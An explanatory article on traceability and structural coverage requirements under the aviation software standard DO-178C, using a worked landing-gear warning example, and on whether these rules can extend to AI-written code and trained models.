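# Traceability requirements in safety-critical software certification, and whether they can cover AI-built systems

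## What certification asks of safety-critical software

Safety-critical software is software whose failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. It moves the control surfaces of airliners and shuts down nuclear reactors when a measurement leaves its safe range. Before such software goes into service, its makers usually have to convince a public regulator that it is safe enough, a process called certification. Much of their evidence concerns how they built the software. They write requirements, which state what the software must do, and other people review them. The makers then keep a record that connects each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Engineers call this record traceability, and each connection in it a trace link.

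Aviation regulators certify an aircraft, an engine or a propeller, and approve software only as part of that product. A program approved in one aircraft therefore needs to be reviewed again before it is used in another.

### Why testing is not enough

According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on showing that an airliner's systems are safe, exhaustive tests and direct inspection may be enough for a system that performs a few functions and is largely independent of the rest of the aircraft. They are not enough for complex or closely connected systems, because either nobody can work out all the states the system might enter or there are too many to test.

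Running the software for a very long time and counting its failures does not help much either. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli of NASA, 1993) uses a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is 10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)), or about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected time to see *r* failures with *n* copies on test is that mean multiplied by *r*/*n*. Testers would therefore expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure is weak statistical evidence. The FAA's threshold for the worst failures, one in a billion per flight hour, is ten times looser, but the expected wait for one failure on one machine is still more than 100,000 years.

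Butler and Finelli also tried a shortcut, fitting a curve to the drop in failure rate as developers remove bugs and then extrapolating. For one program from an earlier experiment, the curve implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Regulators therefore rely on what the FAA calls development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. Software does not wear out as hardware does, so its faults come from mistakes people made while writing the requirements, design or code. Regulators look for evidence in that work, including reviews, analyses and tests. This evidence is indirect, because a record of careful work does not measure how often the finished program will fail.

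### From a hazard to an assurance level

The worse a failure would be, the more of this work the makers must do. Engineers settle how much in the safety assessment, where they list hazards, rate their severity and set an assurance level for each component.

In an airliner, for example, a computer draws the aircraft's pitch and bank on the pilots' screens, and the pilots rely on this display in cloud, when they cannot see the horizon. Assessors first list the ways in which this function could fail. John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that failure includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function. A blank screen is a loss of function, which the pilots notice at once and handle by turning to the standby instrument. A screen that shows level wings while the aircraft rolls is a malfunction, and if both pilots' screens show the same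 wrong picture, the crew may fly an otherwise working aircraft into the ground.

The assessors would rate that second failure catastrophic. Under the FAA's guidance, no single failure may cause it, and it must be so improbable that nobody expects it to happen in the whole service life of all aircraft of the type. The worst effect of a program's misbehaviour sets its assurance level, so software that could produce the wrong picture gets the strictest level, A.

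Civil aviation has five levels. The last column below gives the number of objectives developers must meet at each level under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft. The number in brackets is how many of those objectives someone other than the author must check.

| Level | Worst failure | What it would mean | Allowed probability per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
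| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less | 71 (30) |
| B | Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less | 69 (18) |
| C | Major | A significant loss of safety margin, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less | 62 (5) |
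| D | Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or a little more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less | 26 (2) |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No limit | 0 |

The probabilities apply to the failure of a whole aircraft function, including its sensors, wiring and computers. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor breaks, but for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave, they have no comparable figure for a mistake in the code. Certification uses the assurance level in place of that figure. The number of objectives rises unevenly across the levels. The big increase in workload comes between D and C, while A and B differ by only two objectives and mostly in how many checks need a second person.

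The level required for a given severity of failure also varies with the kind of aircraft. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control. On an airliner, the same failure would require level A.

### Requirements, checks and second pairs of eyes

Suppose the safety assessment for the pilots' screens leads to this requirement: when the two attitude sensors disagree by more than five degrees, the display shall show a warning within one second. A programmer writes the code that compares the sensors. A tester writes a test that feeds in a disagreement of six degrees and times the warning. Trace links connect the requirement to the code, to the test, and to the system requirement it came from. DO-178C has detailed rules for these links. Anyone can use them to start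 from the requirement and find out whether somebody implemented and tested it, or to start from a piece of code and find out why it is there.

Running the six-degree test is part of verification, which checks that the product meets its requirements. Validation checks that the requirements are the right ones. If a crew could lose control at a disagreement of four degrees, then five degrees is too generous, but testing the code against the requirement would not reveal this, because the code could implement the wrong number correctly. Under the FAA's guidance on system design, developers must validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them.

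Independence is the rule that some checks fall to a person who did not write the item in question. An author who misunderstood a requirement when writing the code will probably misunderstand it in the same way when reviewing it. (Whether two sessions with the same AI model would count as two people is not something the committee behind DO-178C had to consider in 2011.)

DO-178C mostly leaves unstated how these pieces together establish safety, so the FAA paid NASA to reconstruct the reasoning. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) presents it as an argument with two main premises. The first is that the software's high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the requirements that the system's designers allotted to software. The second is that the program that runs on the aircraft satisfies those high-level requirements. Both are necessary because a program could satisfy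 its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to do its job if someone garbled them when deriving them from the system-level requirements.

Traceability supports the argument that software correctly implements its requirements. A separate safety assessment has to put the right safety demands into the system requirements. Developers also send the assessors any requirement that arose during design and does not trace directly to a higher one (a derived requirement), in case it creates a hazard nobody had considered. If the assessment is wrong or out of date, software with a complete set of trace links will still implement the wrong behaviour.

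Holloway and Graydon also could find no stated reason in many places, either in DO-178C or in its companion volume of explanations, why meeting a given set of objectives should be enough. This did little harm while everyone built software in roughly the same way. But when a company proposes to replace an objective because an AI was involved, there is often no official account of what that objective contributed, and so nothing to measure the substitute against.

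### Who writes the rules, and who accepts them

Industry bodies write technical standards, and public regulators decide whether following a standard is good enough evidence that a product meets the law.

RTCA, an American standards organisation, develops DO-178C with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. RTCA issued the first version in 1982. A complete rewrite in 1992 introduced the scale from A to E, and a joint committee finished the current version in November 2011. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the companion documents on the levels above software. ARP4754 covers developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761 covers assessing their safety. In the nuclear industry, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes standards including IEC 60880, and national regulators decide what evidence they will accept from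 plants in their own country.

Section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations requires a manufacturer to design an airliner's systems so that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable and does not result from a single fault. The section has no clause on trace links. In its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA recognises DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance. A company that chooses this means must follow it in every respect that applies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in its counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). An applicant to EASA may propose another method if it ensures equivalent software safety and the agency approves it for the particular product.

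According to Rushby, the regulator and manufacturer settle the terms of certification early. The regulator consults the manufacturer and decides which regulations and special conditions apply, and the manufacturer then proposes how it will satisfy them. Nearly all manufacturers in commercial aviation propose DO-178C.

The demand for traceability therefore comes from the standards, and regulators could accept an alternative without a new law. In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues at Airbus and the University of Toulouse expected that models that finish training before installation would need no change to the regulations, but found a gap in the standards. In its AI roadmap, the FAA likewise expects the existing regulations to be adequate for such models but calls the current software guidance inadequate for them.

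EUROCAE and SAE are trying to fill that gap with ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard for aviation products that contain AI. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) highlights it among almost 150 standards in preparation. In June 2026 the planned publication date was the end of the year, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026), a presentation from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems.

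### AI that writes the code, and AI that is the product

Arguments about "AI in certified systems" often run together two situations that have little in common.

In one case, a developer uses an AI model to write ordinary source code. Only the code goes into the aircraft, and an engineer can read it, connect it to a requirement and test it like any other code. The FAA's position in its roadmap is that companies are responsible for their products, and for demonstrating that those products comply, regardless of how they created the material. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, adds that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Qualification is the special evidence regulators demand of a tool whose output people rely on without such checking. Full verification is the difficult part, because an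 AI can produce code much faster than people can review it.

In the other situation, the AI is the product. The behaviour of a trained model, such as a neural network, comes from numerical parameters fitted to data. Vidot and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the runway in a camera image. Nobody can list every way a runway may look in all weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and the training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model gives the right answers. The result is a long calculation in which no single number can be traced to a requirement. In conventional engineering, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from a higher one and can explain the link. The FAA writes that with a trained model "those links are broken".

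The FAA also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once installed, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. A company can assess learned AI before release and then assess each update. The FAA's near-term plans concern learned AI, and it considers learning AI a subject for research.

There are four main views on whether regulators can extend the demand for traced, human-reviewed requirements to AI-written code or trained models. One is that AI-written code fits the existing rules, because the developer must produce the same reviewed requirements, code and tests whatever wrote the first draft. People who work on trained models more often argue for moving the tracing to data and training, so that developers connect requirements to datasets and show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process. Others would judge the finished system by its behaviour in tests and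 in service, and give much less weight to how it was developed. The most cautious would keep untraceable components out of critical functions, or let them act only under a run-time monitor, a simple, conventionally certified component that checks their output and overrides it when necessary.

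## How aviation rules trace each line of code to a requirement

Under DO-178C, developers describe the software in increasingly detailed layers and record how the items in one layer connect to those in the next.

The system requirements are at the top and cover the whole system, including its sensors and computers. The software team develops high-level requirements from the system requirements that software must carry out. *Requirements Engineering Management Findings Report* (Lempia and Miller, 2009), which two engineers at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins wrote for the FAA, concludes that high-level requirements should describe the software from the outside and generally leave out its design. Designers then refine the high-level requirements into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

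Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, while testers use the requirements to write test cases with inputs and expected outputs. The testers then turn the cases into test procedures, run them and record the results. A test is linked to a line of code only through the requirement they share. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, who headed a company that verifies airborne software and sat on the DO-178C committee, explains that testers who work from the code risk checking what it does instead of what it should do. He considers such tests a violation of the standard.

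The name for the whole record is trace data. It covers six pairs of items:

- system requirements and high-level requirements
- high-level and low-level requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
- requirements and test cases
- test cases and test procedures
- test procedures and test results

A small project can keep all of this in one table. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, reading the table from left to right traces forward, and reading it from right to left traces backward. Forward tracing reveals missing code or tests, and backward tracing reveals code that nobody asked for.

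### A landing gear warning

Suppose an aircraft needs a horn to warn pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. This example is far smaller than a real one but has all the same parts.

- **System requirement S1.** The aircraft shall warn the crew if it is close to landing and the landing gear may not be locked.
- **High-level requirement H1.** The software shall sound the horn when, and only when, the aircraft is below 1,000 ft and either the gear is not locked or the gear sensor is invalid.
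- **Low-level requirement L1.** Set `horn` to ON when `altitude_ft` is less than 1000 and either `gear_locked` is false or `sensor_valid` is false.
- **Low-level requirement L2.** Set `horn` to OFF in all other cases.
- **Low-level requirement L3 (derived).** Set `sensor_valid` to false when the latest gear reading is more than 200 milliseconds old, and to true otherwise.

A programmer writes five lines of code from these requirements. In the programming language C, `&&` means "and", `||` means "or" and `!` means "not".

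```
1  sensor_valid = (reading_age_ms <= 200);
2  if (altitude_ft < 1000 && (!gear_locked || !sensor_valid))
3      horn = ON;
4  else
5      horn = OFF;
```

The team's trace table looks like this:

| System | High-level | Low-level | Code lines | Test case and expected output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | H1 | L1 | 2, 3 | T1: 900 ft, gear not locked, reading 50 ms old. Horn on | Pass |
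| S1 | H1 | L1 | 2, 3 | T2: 900 ft, gear locked, reading 500 ms old. Horn on | Pass |
| S1 | H1 | L2 | 2, 4, 5 | T3: 900 ft, gear locked, reading 50 ms old. Horn off | Pass |
| S1 | H1 | L2 | 2, 4, 5 | T4: 1,500 ft, gear not locked, reading 50 ms old. Horn off | Pass |
| None | None | L3 | 1 | T5: readings 200 and 201 ms old. Sensor valid, then invalid | Pass |

If the programmer had forgotten lines 4 and 5, the horn would never stop once it had started. Anyone reading the table from left to right could notice that the requirement to turn the horn off had no code.

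An incomplete link is harder to see than a missing one. If the designer had left the sensor out of L1, H1 would still have two low-level requirements under it and the table would have no empty cells. Somebody has to compare H1 with L1 and L2 and judge whether they fully cover it. This can be difficult in real projects, where one high-level requirement may need several low-level ones and one low-level requirement may serve several high-level ones. Romanski told Electronic Design that the FAA's designated reviewers kept asking his company to explain such links, so it began attaching a written justification to any link that was not obvious and reviewing the justifications along with the requirements. He said the justifications also help with change impact analysis, which identifies what else needs review or retesting after a change.

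### A line that nobody asked for

Now suppose that a programmer testing the software on a bench gets tired of the horn and adds a sixth line:

```
6  if (bench_mode) horn = OFF;
```

The programmer forgets to take it out. If a fault sets `bench_mode` to true in flight, the pilots will get no warning that the wheels are up.

All five tests still pass, because none of them turns on bench mode. A reviewer who starts from the code and looks for the requirement behind each line will find none for line 6. Engineers can also catch the problem by running the tests drawn from the requirements while a tool records which parts of the code execute, because the instruction on line 6 to silence the horn never runs. According to Romanski, when tests do not reach some of the code, the requirements or the tests may be incomplete, a programmer may have added something, or the compiler, the tool that translates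 source code into machine instructions, may have inserted extra code.

The example also shows a problem with generating tests from the code. A tool that reads line 6 could produce a test that turns on bench mode and checks for silence. The test would pass, and line 6 would no longer show up as unexecuted, even though the line still had no requirement. A programmer could also hide the line by linking it to L2, the requirement to turn the horn off. Only a person who compared the two would see that the link is wrong.

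### Dead and deactivated code

Line 6 is extraneous code, meaning any code that does not trace to a system or software requirement. This definition comes from the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers to what changed in DO-178C.

Dead code is extraneous code that entered the program through a development error and cannot run in any configuration of the aircraft. An instruction that sounds the horn when the altitude is both below 1,000 ft and above 2,000 ft would be dead. Line 6 is not dead, because it can run in bench mode. In both cases, developers should remove the code and work out whether the removal calls for new tests.

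Deactivated code also stays idle, but on purpose. A manufacturer might sell the same program for a small aircraft whose wheels do not retract, with a setting that turns the gear warning off. The warning code never runs on that aircraft, yet it traces to requirements and belongs in the program. Pothon (2012), a member of the DO-178C committee, explains in the guide *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* that developers must identify deactivated code in their plans, design a mechanism that stops it from running by accident, and develop it as carefully as the rest. They may do less for code that they never intend to run in any configuration. According to the FAA, some developers checked only the mechanism that kept the code switched off under the previous edition of the standard, and DO-178C made clear that the code itself must comply too.

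### Requirements that arise during design

Line 1 of the gear warning traces up to L3, the 200-millisecond limit, but L3 doesn't trace to any higher requirement. H1 mentions an invalid sensor but doesn't specify how old a reading may be, so the designer had to choose the limit.

DO-178C allows this, because designers make decisions that nobody could have foreseen when writing the higher requirements. L3 is a derived requirement, meaning that it does not trace directly to a higher one. DO-178B gave the example of software to handle interrupts, the signals that make a processor drop its current task and attend to something urgent. Designers cannot know what interrupt handling the software will need until someone has chosen the computer. According to Pothon, DO-178C also counts a requirement as derived if it specifies behaviour beyond what the higher requirements call for, such as limits on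 the size of numbers in a calculation.

Developers must record the reason for each derived requirement and send both to the system engineers, including those who do the safety assessment. Suppose the gear sensor takes 300 milliseconds to restart after a brief dip in power, and such dips are common during approach. L3 would then set off the horn for no reason on many landings, and crews would learn to ignore it. The system engineers should know about the power supply, though the software designer may not. The FAA tells its engineers to look for evidence that developers sent these requirements and that the system engineers responded.

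The bench-mode line would also need a derived requirement to stay in the code, and the safety assessors would have to decide whether they could accept a switch that silences the gear warning.

### Which levels require tracing to code

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, write that under DO-178C each requirement must trace to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases and the test results. This is a common way to summarise the standard, but it is true only at levels A, B and C. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, set out which development objectives apply at each level, and Electronic Design's *DO-178C Enhances Safety-Critical Avionics Software Development* describes how far the tracing must reach. Together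 they give the following picture:

| What developers must do | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send derived high-level requirements to the safety assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write low-level requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send derived low-level requirements to the safety assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trace requirements to source code and back | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
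| Trace source code to the executable program | Yes | No | No | No |

The last kind of tracing, which applies only at level A, exists because many compilers add branches that are not in the source code. Developers have to identify these branches and verify that they are correct.

At level D, developers have to trace only as far as the high-level requirements, so they don't have to show which requirement each line of code serves. They may still need to keep low-level requirements and source code because, as Pothon points out, two other objectives depend on them. One concerns the barriers between programs of different levels that share a computer, and the other requires the company to be able to regenerate the software from its archive. If the gear warning were a level D system, its developers would have to test H1, and T1 to T4 would pass with the bench-mode line in place. They could deliver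 that line to customers after doing all the tracing the standard requires.

Dmitriev and colleagues use this gap to argue that a trained neural network could already meet every objective at level D.

### Who checks whose work

At levels A and B, someone other than the author must check that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements. Levels C and D also require this check, but the author may do it.

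For tests against the low-level requirements, the committee considered how many people a company needs. According to Pothon, it accepted two arrangements in which programmers don't write the tests for their own code. One engineer may write both the low-level requirements and the code if somebody else writes the test cases, or both the low-level requirements and the test cases if somebody else writes the code.

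Two people are therefore enough for this step. But if the author of L1 misunderstood H1, the programmer and the tester could both follow the wrong instruction. Whoever compared L1 with H1, or a tester working directly from H1, would have to catch the mistake.

### How the rule developed

DO-178 came out in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. DO-178B introduced the formal division into high-level and low-level requirements, with separate objectives for each, in 1992. It already called for tracing in both directions. The FAA describes this requirement as "obscured" in the text, although in practice reviewers had always checked both directions.

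RTCA and EUROCAE set up the committee for the next edition in December 2004. Pothon reports that its members thought DO-178B had struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and wanted to improve it "without raising the bar". Seven years later, DO-178C made four main changes that bear on tracing:

- Trace data became a separate item that developers must produce and keep. Before, it had been part of the verification records.
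- A new section stated explicitly that test cases, procedures and results must trace back to requirements.
- Developers had to send derived requirements to the system engineers generally, as well as to the safety assessment.
- Level D lost its objectives to develop low-level requirements and source code.

The number of objectives at level A rose from 66 to 71. Two of the additions concern quality assurance, and one concerns the code that compilers insert, which DO-178B had mentioned in its text but not in its tables.

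The remaining two concern data files that change how a program behaves without changing its code. Suppose the manufacturer of the gear warning moved the 1,000 ft limit into a separate file so each type of aircraft could have its own limit. Line 2 of the code would no longer contain the number, so tracing the code alone would miss it. Under DO-178C, the high-level requirements must describe the file's structure, how the software uses it and, where applicable, the value of each entry. Somebody must also verify that the file is correct and complete.

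The FAA told its engineers that the new tracing sections would make little difference to their work. Today's tracing rule is in substance the 1992 rule, stated more clearly.

### What counts as a low-level requirement

For their 2009 report, Lempia and Miller surveyed the industry and were surprised by how many questions people still had about writing and managing requirements under DO-178B, more than a decade after it came out. Much of the confusion was about low-level requirements.

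DO-178B let designers refine high-level requirements through several layers, but its section on verification mentioned only high-level and low-level requirements. In large projects, this left the requirements in the middle layers without a clear category. For example, one component might manage all of an aircraft's landing alerts, with the gear warning as one small part. The component's requirements do not come from an analysis of the system requirements, so by definition they are not high-level. A programmer could not write code from them without more detail, so they are not low-level either. Romanski's company treated everything below the high-level requirements as low-level. This is workable, but it stretches the definition, since only the bottom layer is detailed enough to code from.

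It is also not always clear whether a requirement is ordinary or derived. When designers split a component into smaller ones, each part gets requirements that its parent did not have, and these may not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. Lempia and Miller suggest that a requirement is generally derived if it changes or further limits the system's externally visible behavior, or if it affects safety. A company that reads the definition more narrowly will send fewer requirements to the safety assessors.

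Some companies tried to avoid the problem by writing only one layer of requirements. The standard permits this when the requirements are simple enough to code from directly and meet the objectives for both levels. Regulators found companies doing it on complex projects, without tracing between the levels or identifying the derived requirements. Guidance that came with DO-178C advises against merging the levels. According to Pothon, the main concern is gaps in the refinement, where so much happens between one requirement and the next that nobody can properly check the link. The FAA tells its engineers to be wary when a single system requirement traces to an excessive number of merged ones.

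Low-level requirements can also be too close to the code. An engineer could turn L1, for example, into line 2 almost word for word. Some developers go further and write low-level requirements in pseudocode, an informal imitation of a programming language. The link to the real code is then nearly always correct, but it shows little more than accurate copying. A test based on such a requirement can only repeat the code's logic. According to Pothon, European authorities prompted guidance that discourages pseudocode for most low-level requirements, because it makes unintended functions hard to spot and tests less able to find wrong or missing behaviour.

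The same question arises with graphical modelling tools, in which engineers draw a system's behaviour as connected blocks. Lempia and Miller found no consensus on which level of requirement the drawings represented, and some critics considered them detailed design or even source code. A supplement to DO-178C now applies the rules for high-level requirements to whatever the engineers developed the drawing from.

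### When the requirement itself is wrong

The gear warning has a serious flaw that its trace table does not show. H1 does not specify whether "below 1,000 ft" means height above the ground or above sea level. If the programmer uses height above sea level, the horn cannot sound for an aircraft landing at Denver, because the airport itself is at about 5,400 ft. Every line of code still traces to a requirement, and all five tests pass.

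DO-178C has other ways to catch this problem. Developers must check the system requirements for ambiguities, inconsistencies and undefined conditions, and someone must review the high-level requirements. But a reviewer has to think about airports and altimeters to see the problem, because following the trace links will not reveal it.

Missing requirements are similar. H1 doesn't specify what the horn should do if the altimeter fails. Testing may reveal this gap, but only if the tester thinks of the failure. DO-178C calls for tests of how the software responds to abnormal inputs, and requires testers to base those tests on requirements too. A tester who tries to write a test for a failed altimeter will find no requirement to base it on, and should send the problem back to whoever wrote the requirements.

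Lempia and Miller cite investigators of safety-critical systems who found that mistakes in requirements were more likely to affect safety than mistakes in design or coding. Part of the reason may be that tracing and testing already catch many design and coding mistakes. In a well-known study at the engineering company TRW, correcting a requirements error cost ten times as much during unit testing as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the product was in service.

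Lempia and Miller recommend that engineers write down their assumptions about the system's environment, such as what an altitude reading refers to, and the reason for each requirement. Doing either might have exposed the flaw in H1. Yet hardly anyone in their survey mentioned documenting such assumptions as a concern.

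## How structural coverage checks the tests and the code

All five tests passed with the bench-mode line in the gear warning code, but none of them ran its instruction to silence the horn. Structural coverage analysis is the search for code that the tests did not run and for the reason they missed it.

### Tests first, coverage afterwards

Under DO-178C, reviewers first check that every requirement has adequate tests. Structural coverage analysis then measures how much of the code those tests reached. People often describe this process backwards, as if testers wrote tests in order to cover the code.

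Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) explain in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, a Boeing study for the FAA, that comparing the tests with the requirements generally reveals functions that programmers left out, while comparing the tests with the code generally reveals functions that they added without a requirement.

A tester who writes tests from the code loses much of this. The official clarification of DO-178B, quoted in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), explains that such tests cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented. Somebody must also have compared what a line did during a test with the requirement it traces to; running the line is not enough. According to Pothon, DO-178C now states explicitly that only tests based on requirements count towards structural coverage.

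### What an uncovered line can mean

There are four standard explanations for code that the tests did not reach, and each calls for a different response:

| Explanation | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | Nobody tested L2, so line 5 never ran | Write a test from the requirement |
| Missing requirement | The code rejects impossible altitude readings, but no requirement mentions them | Write the requirement, send it to the safety assessment if it is derived, and test it |
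| Dead or other extraneous code | Line 6 silences the horn in bench mode | Remove it and decide what to retest |
| Deactivated code | The gear warning is switched off on an aircraft with fixed wheels | Show which configuration uses it, test it there, and show that it cannot run by accident elsewhere |

*SWE-189*, the page on code coverage in NASA's software handbook, gives the same four explanations but is more lenient about dead code, which a project may leave in place untested if the managers are satisfied that it cannot run accidentally. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools to the aviation industry, advises removing it.

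Most of these turned up in a real program. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) studied about 6,000 lines of C that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. After testing the program against its specification, they measured coverage and looked into the gaps. Nobody had tested what happened if the satellite entered one of its operating modes with its solar paddles already open. The code checked for implausible voltages, but the specification didn't mention this check. The developers removed one function for limiting the magnetic coils, which never ran because another part of the program already did its job.

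Dupuy and Leveson also found a branch that never ran because the code was wrong. An early version recorded the state of the paddles as 0 or 1. The developers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so "all open" became 15, but some of the code still checked for 1. With the paddles open, the program therefore used the figures for a satellite with its paddles folded. The earlier tests missed the error because the two sets of figures were similar.

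### Statements, decisions and conditions

Developers of level A, B and C software must measure structural coverage, and the required measure gets stricter from C to A. Level D requires tests of the high-level requirements but no structural coverage.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement at least once | A, B, C |
| Decision coverage | Use every entry and exit point, and make every decision come out both true and false | A, B |
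| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Do the same, make every condition both true and false, and show that each condition changes the decision's outcome on its own | A |

A condition is a single true-or-false expression, such as `altitude_ft < 1000`. A decision is the whole expression built from conditions, such as everything inside the brackets after `if` on line 2 of the gear warning. A neural network's program contains few meaningful decisions of this kind, so these measures provide little information about it.

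The weaker measures, statement and decision coverage, are easy to satisfy. T1 (900 ft, gear not locked, sensor valid) and T3 (the same with the gear locked) achieve both in full, because together they run all five lines of the gear warning and make the decision come out both ways. Yet a program that ignored the altitude and the sensor and sounded the horn whenever the gear was unlocked would pass both tests.

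Testing every combination of conditions would be the most thorough approach, but the number of combinations doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of some 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne computers, about 81% had only one condition, but two had 36 or more. Thirty-six independent conditions have about 69 billion combinations, which would take nearly 22 years to test at 100 per second. MC/DC needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so the minimum here is 37.

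### The gear warning under MC/DC

Line 2 of the gear warning has the form A AND (B OR C), where A means that the aircraft is below 1,000 ft, B that the gear is not locked, and C that the sensor is invalid. Three conditions give eight combinations, and the tests the team already has use four of them:

| A: below 1,000 ft | B: gear not locked | C: sensor invalid | Horn | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
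| True | True | True | On | None |
| True | True | False | On | T1 |
| True | False | True | On | T2 |
| True | False | False | Off | T3 |
| False | True | True | Off | None |
| False | True | False | Off | T4 |
| False | False | True | Off | None |
| False | False | False | Off | None |

To show that a condition matters on its own, the tester finds two tests that differ only in that condition and give different results. Writing T for true and F for false, in the order A, B, C:

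- **Altitude (A):** T1 (TTF) turns the horn on and T4 (FTF) leaves it off.
- **Gear (B):** T1 (TTF) turns the horn on and T3 (TFF) leaves it off.
- **Sensor (C):** T2 (TFT) turns the horn on and T3 (TFF) leaves it off.

The four tests therefore satisfy MC/DC, although the testers wrote them from H1, L1 and L2 without looking at the code.

Strict pairs are impossible when the same variable appears twice in a decision, as in (A AND B) OR (A AND C), because one A cannot change without the other. Pothon explains that DO-178C officially allows a variant called masking MC/DC, which can handle some of these cases. It lets the tester change other conditions too, if analysis of the logic shows that they could not have caused the change in the outcome.

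### What full coverage can miss

Suppose the programmer wrote line 2 with an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. All four tests would still pass. They would also satisfy MC/DC for the faulty code, so the coverage report would show no gaps. The two versions differ only for TTT, when the aircraft is low, the gear is unlocked and the sensor is invalid, and the faulty version gives no warning. This combination could occur on a real flight if damage to the landing gear also cut the sensor's cable.

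Hayhurst and colleagues point out that only a test with both inputs true can distinguish OR from exclusive OR. MC/DC does not require this test, but they suggest considering it.

Full MC/DC can also miss a wrong number. If the programmer had typed 1400 instead of 1000, the tests at 900 and 1,500 ft would still pass and still achieve full MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing just below a limit, exactly at it and just above it, which for the gear warning could mean 999, 1,000 and 1,001 ft. A careful tester could think of these tests, and of TTT, by reading the requirement, but the coverage report wouldn't show that they were missing.

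The coverage report may also be inaccurate. Many tools insert extra instructions into the program to record what runs, so developers usually run the tests again on the unmodified program and compare the results. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) ran a trial set of checks they had written for coverage tools on three such tools and found anomalies in all of them.

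### Code that the compiler adds

Developers usually measure coverage on the source code, but the aircraft runs the compiler's output, called object code. Suppose the gear warning looked up its altitude limit in a table with one entry for each type of aircraft. A compiler for Ada, a language used in avionics, would normally add a check that the entry exists, with a branch to follow if it doesn't. This branch is not in the source code, so the tests could cover all the source without taking it. Boris Beizer, who wrote a textbook on software testing, estimated that tests covering every source statement in logic-heavy code might cover 75% or less of the object code (cited by Hayhurst and colleagues).

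Developers at level A must identify and verify such additions, but they don't have to repeat the MC/DC analysis on them. Hayhurst and colleagues call the belief that they do a common misconception. According to Pothon, official guidance suggests examining a representative set of source code sequences instead of the whole program. He adds that DO-178C extends the duty beyond the compiler to other tools that help produce the final program, such as the linker, which joins the compiled parts.

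Tracing source code to object code has become easier to automate. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe a tool they developed to do this for an Airbus control system. Certification authorities accepted the process built around the tool for use at level A.

Developers may also measure coverage directly on the object code, but Chilenski and Kurtz showed that taking every branch there is not generally equivalent to MC/DC. The gear warning illustrates this if the programmer writes line 2 in a different order, as (B OR C) AND A. The program stops evaluating the expression as soon as it knows the answer, and three tests are enough to take every branch both ways:

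- gear not locked, below 1,000 ft: horn on
- gear locked, sensor invalid, above 1,000 ft: horn off
- gear locked, sensor valid, at any altitude: horn off

A program that ignored the sensor completely would pass all three.

Chilenski and Kurtz also studied object-oriented languages, whose compilers add code to create and destroy the program's data structures. They concluded that developers who use these languages and measure coverage on the object code would need to trace that code to the source code at levels B and C too.

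### Connections between components

Components can fail to work together even if every line of each one runs correctly in tests. Data coupling means one component depends on data from another, and control coupling means one component affects whether or when another runs. At levels A, B and C, developers must show that their tests exercised both kinds of coupling.

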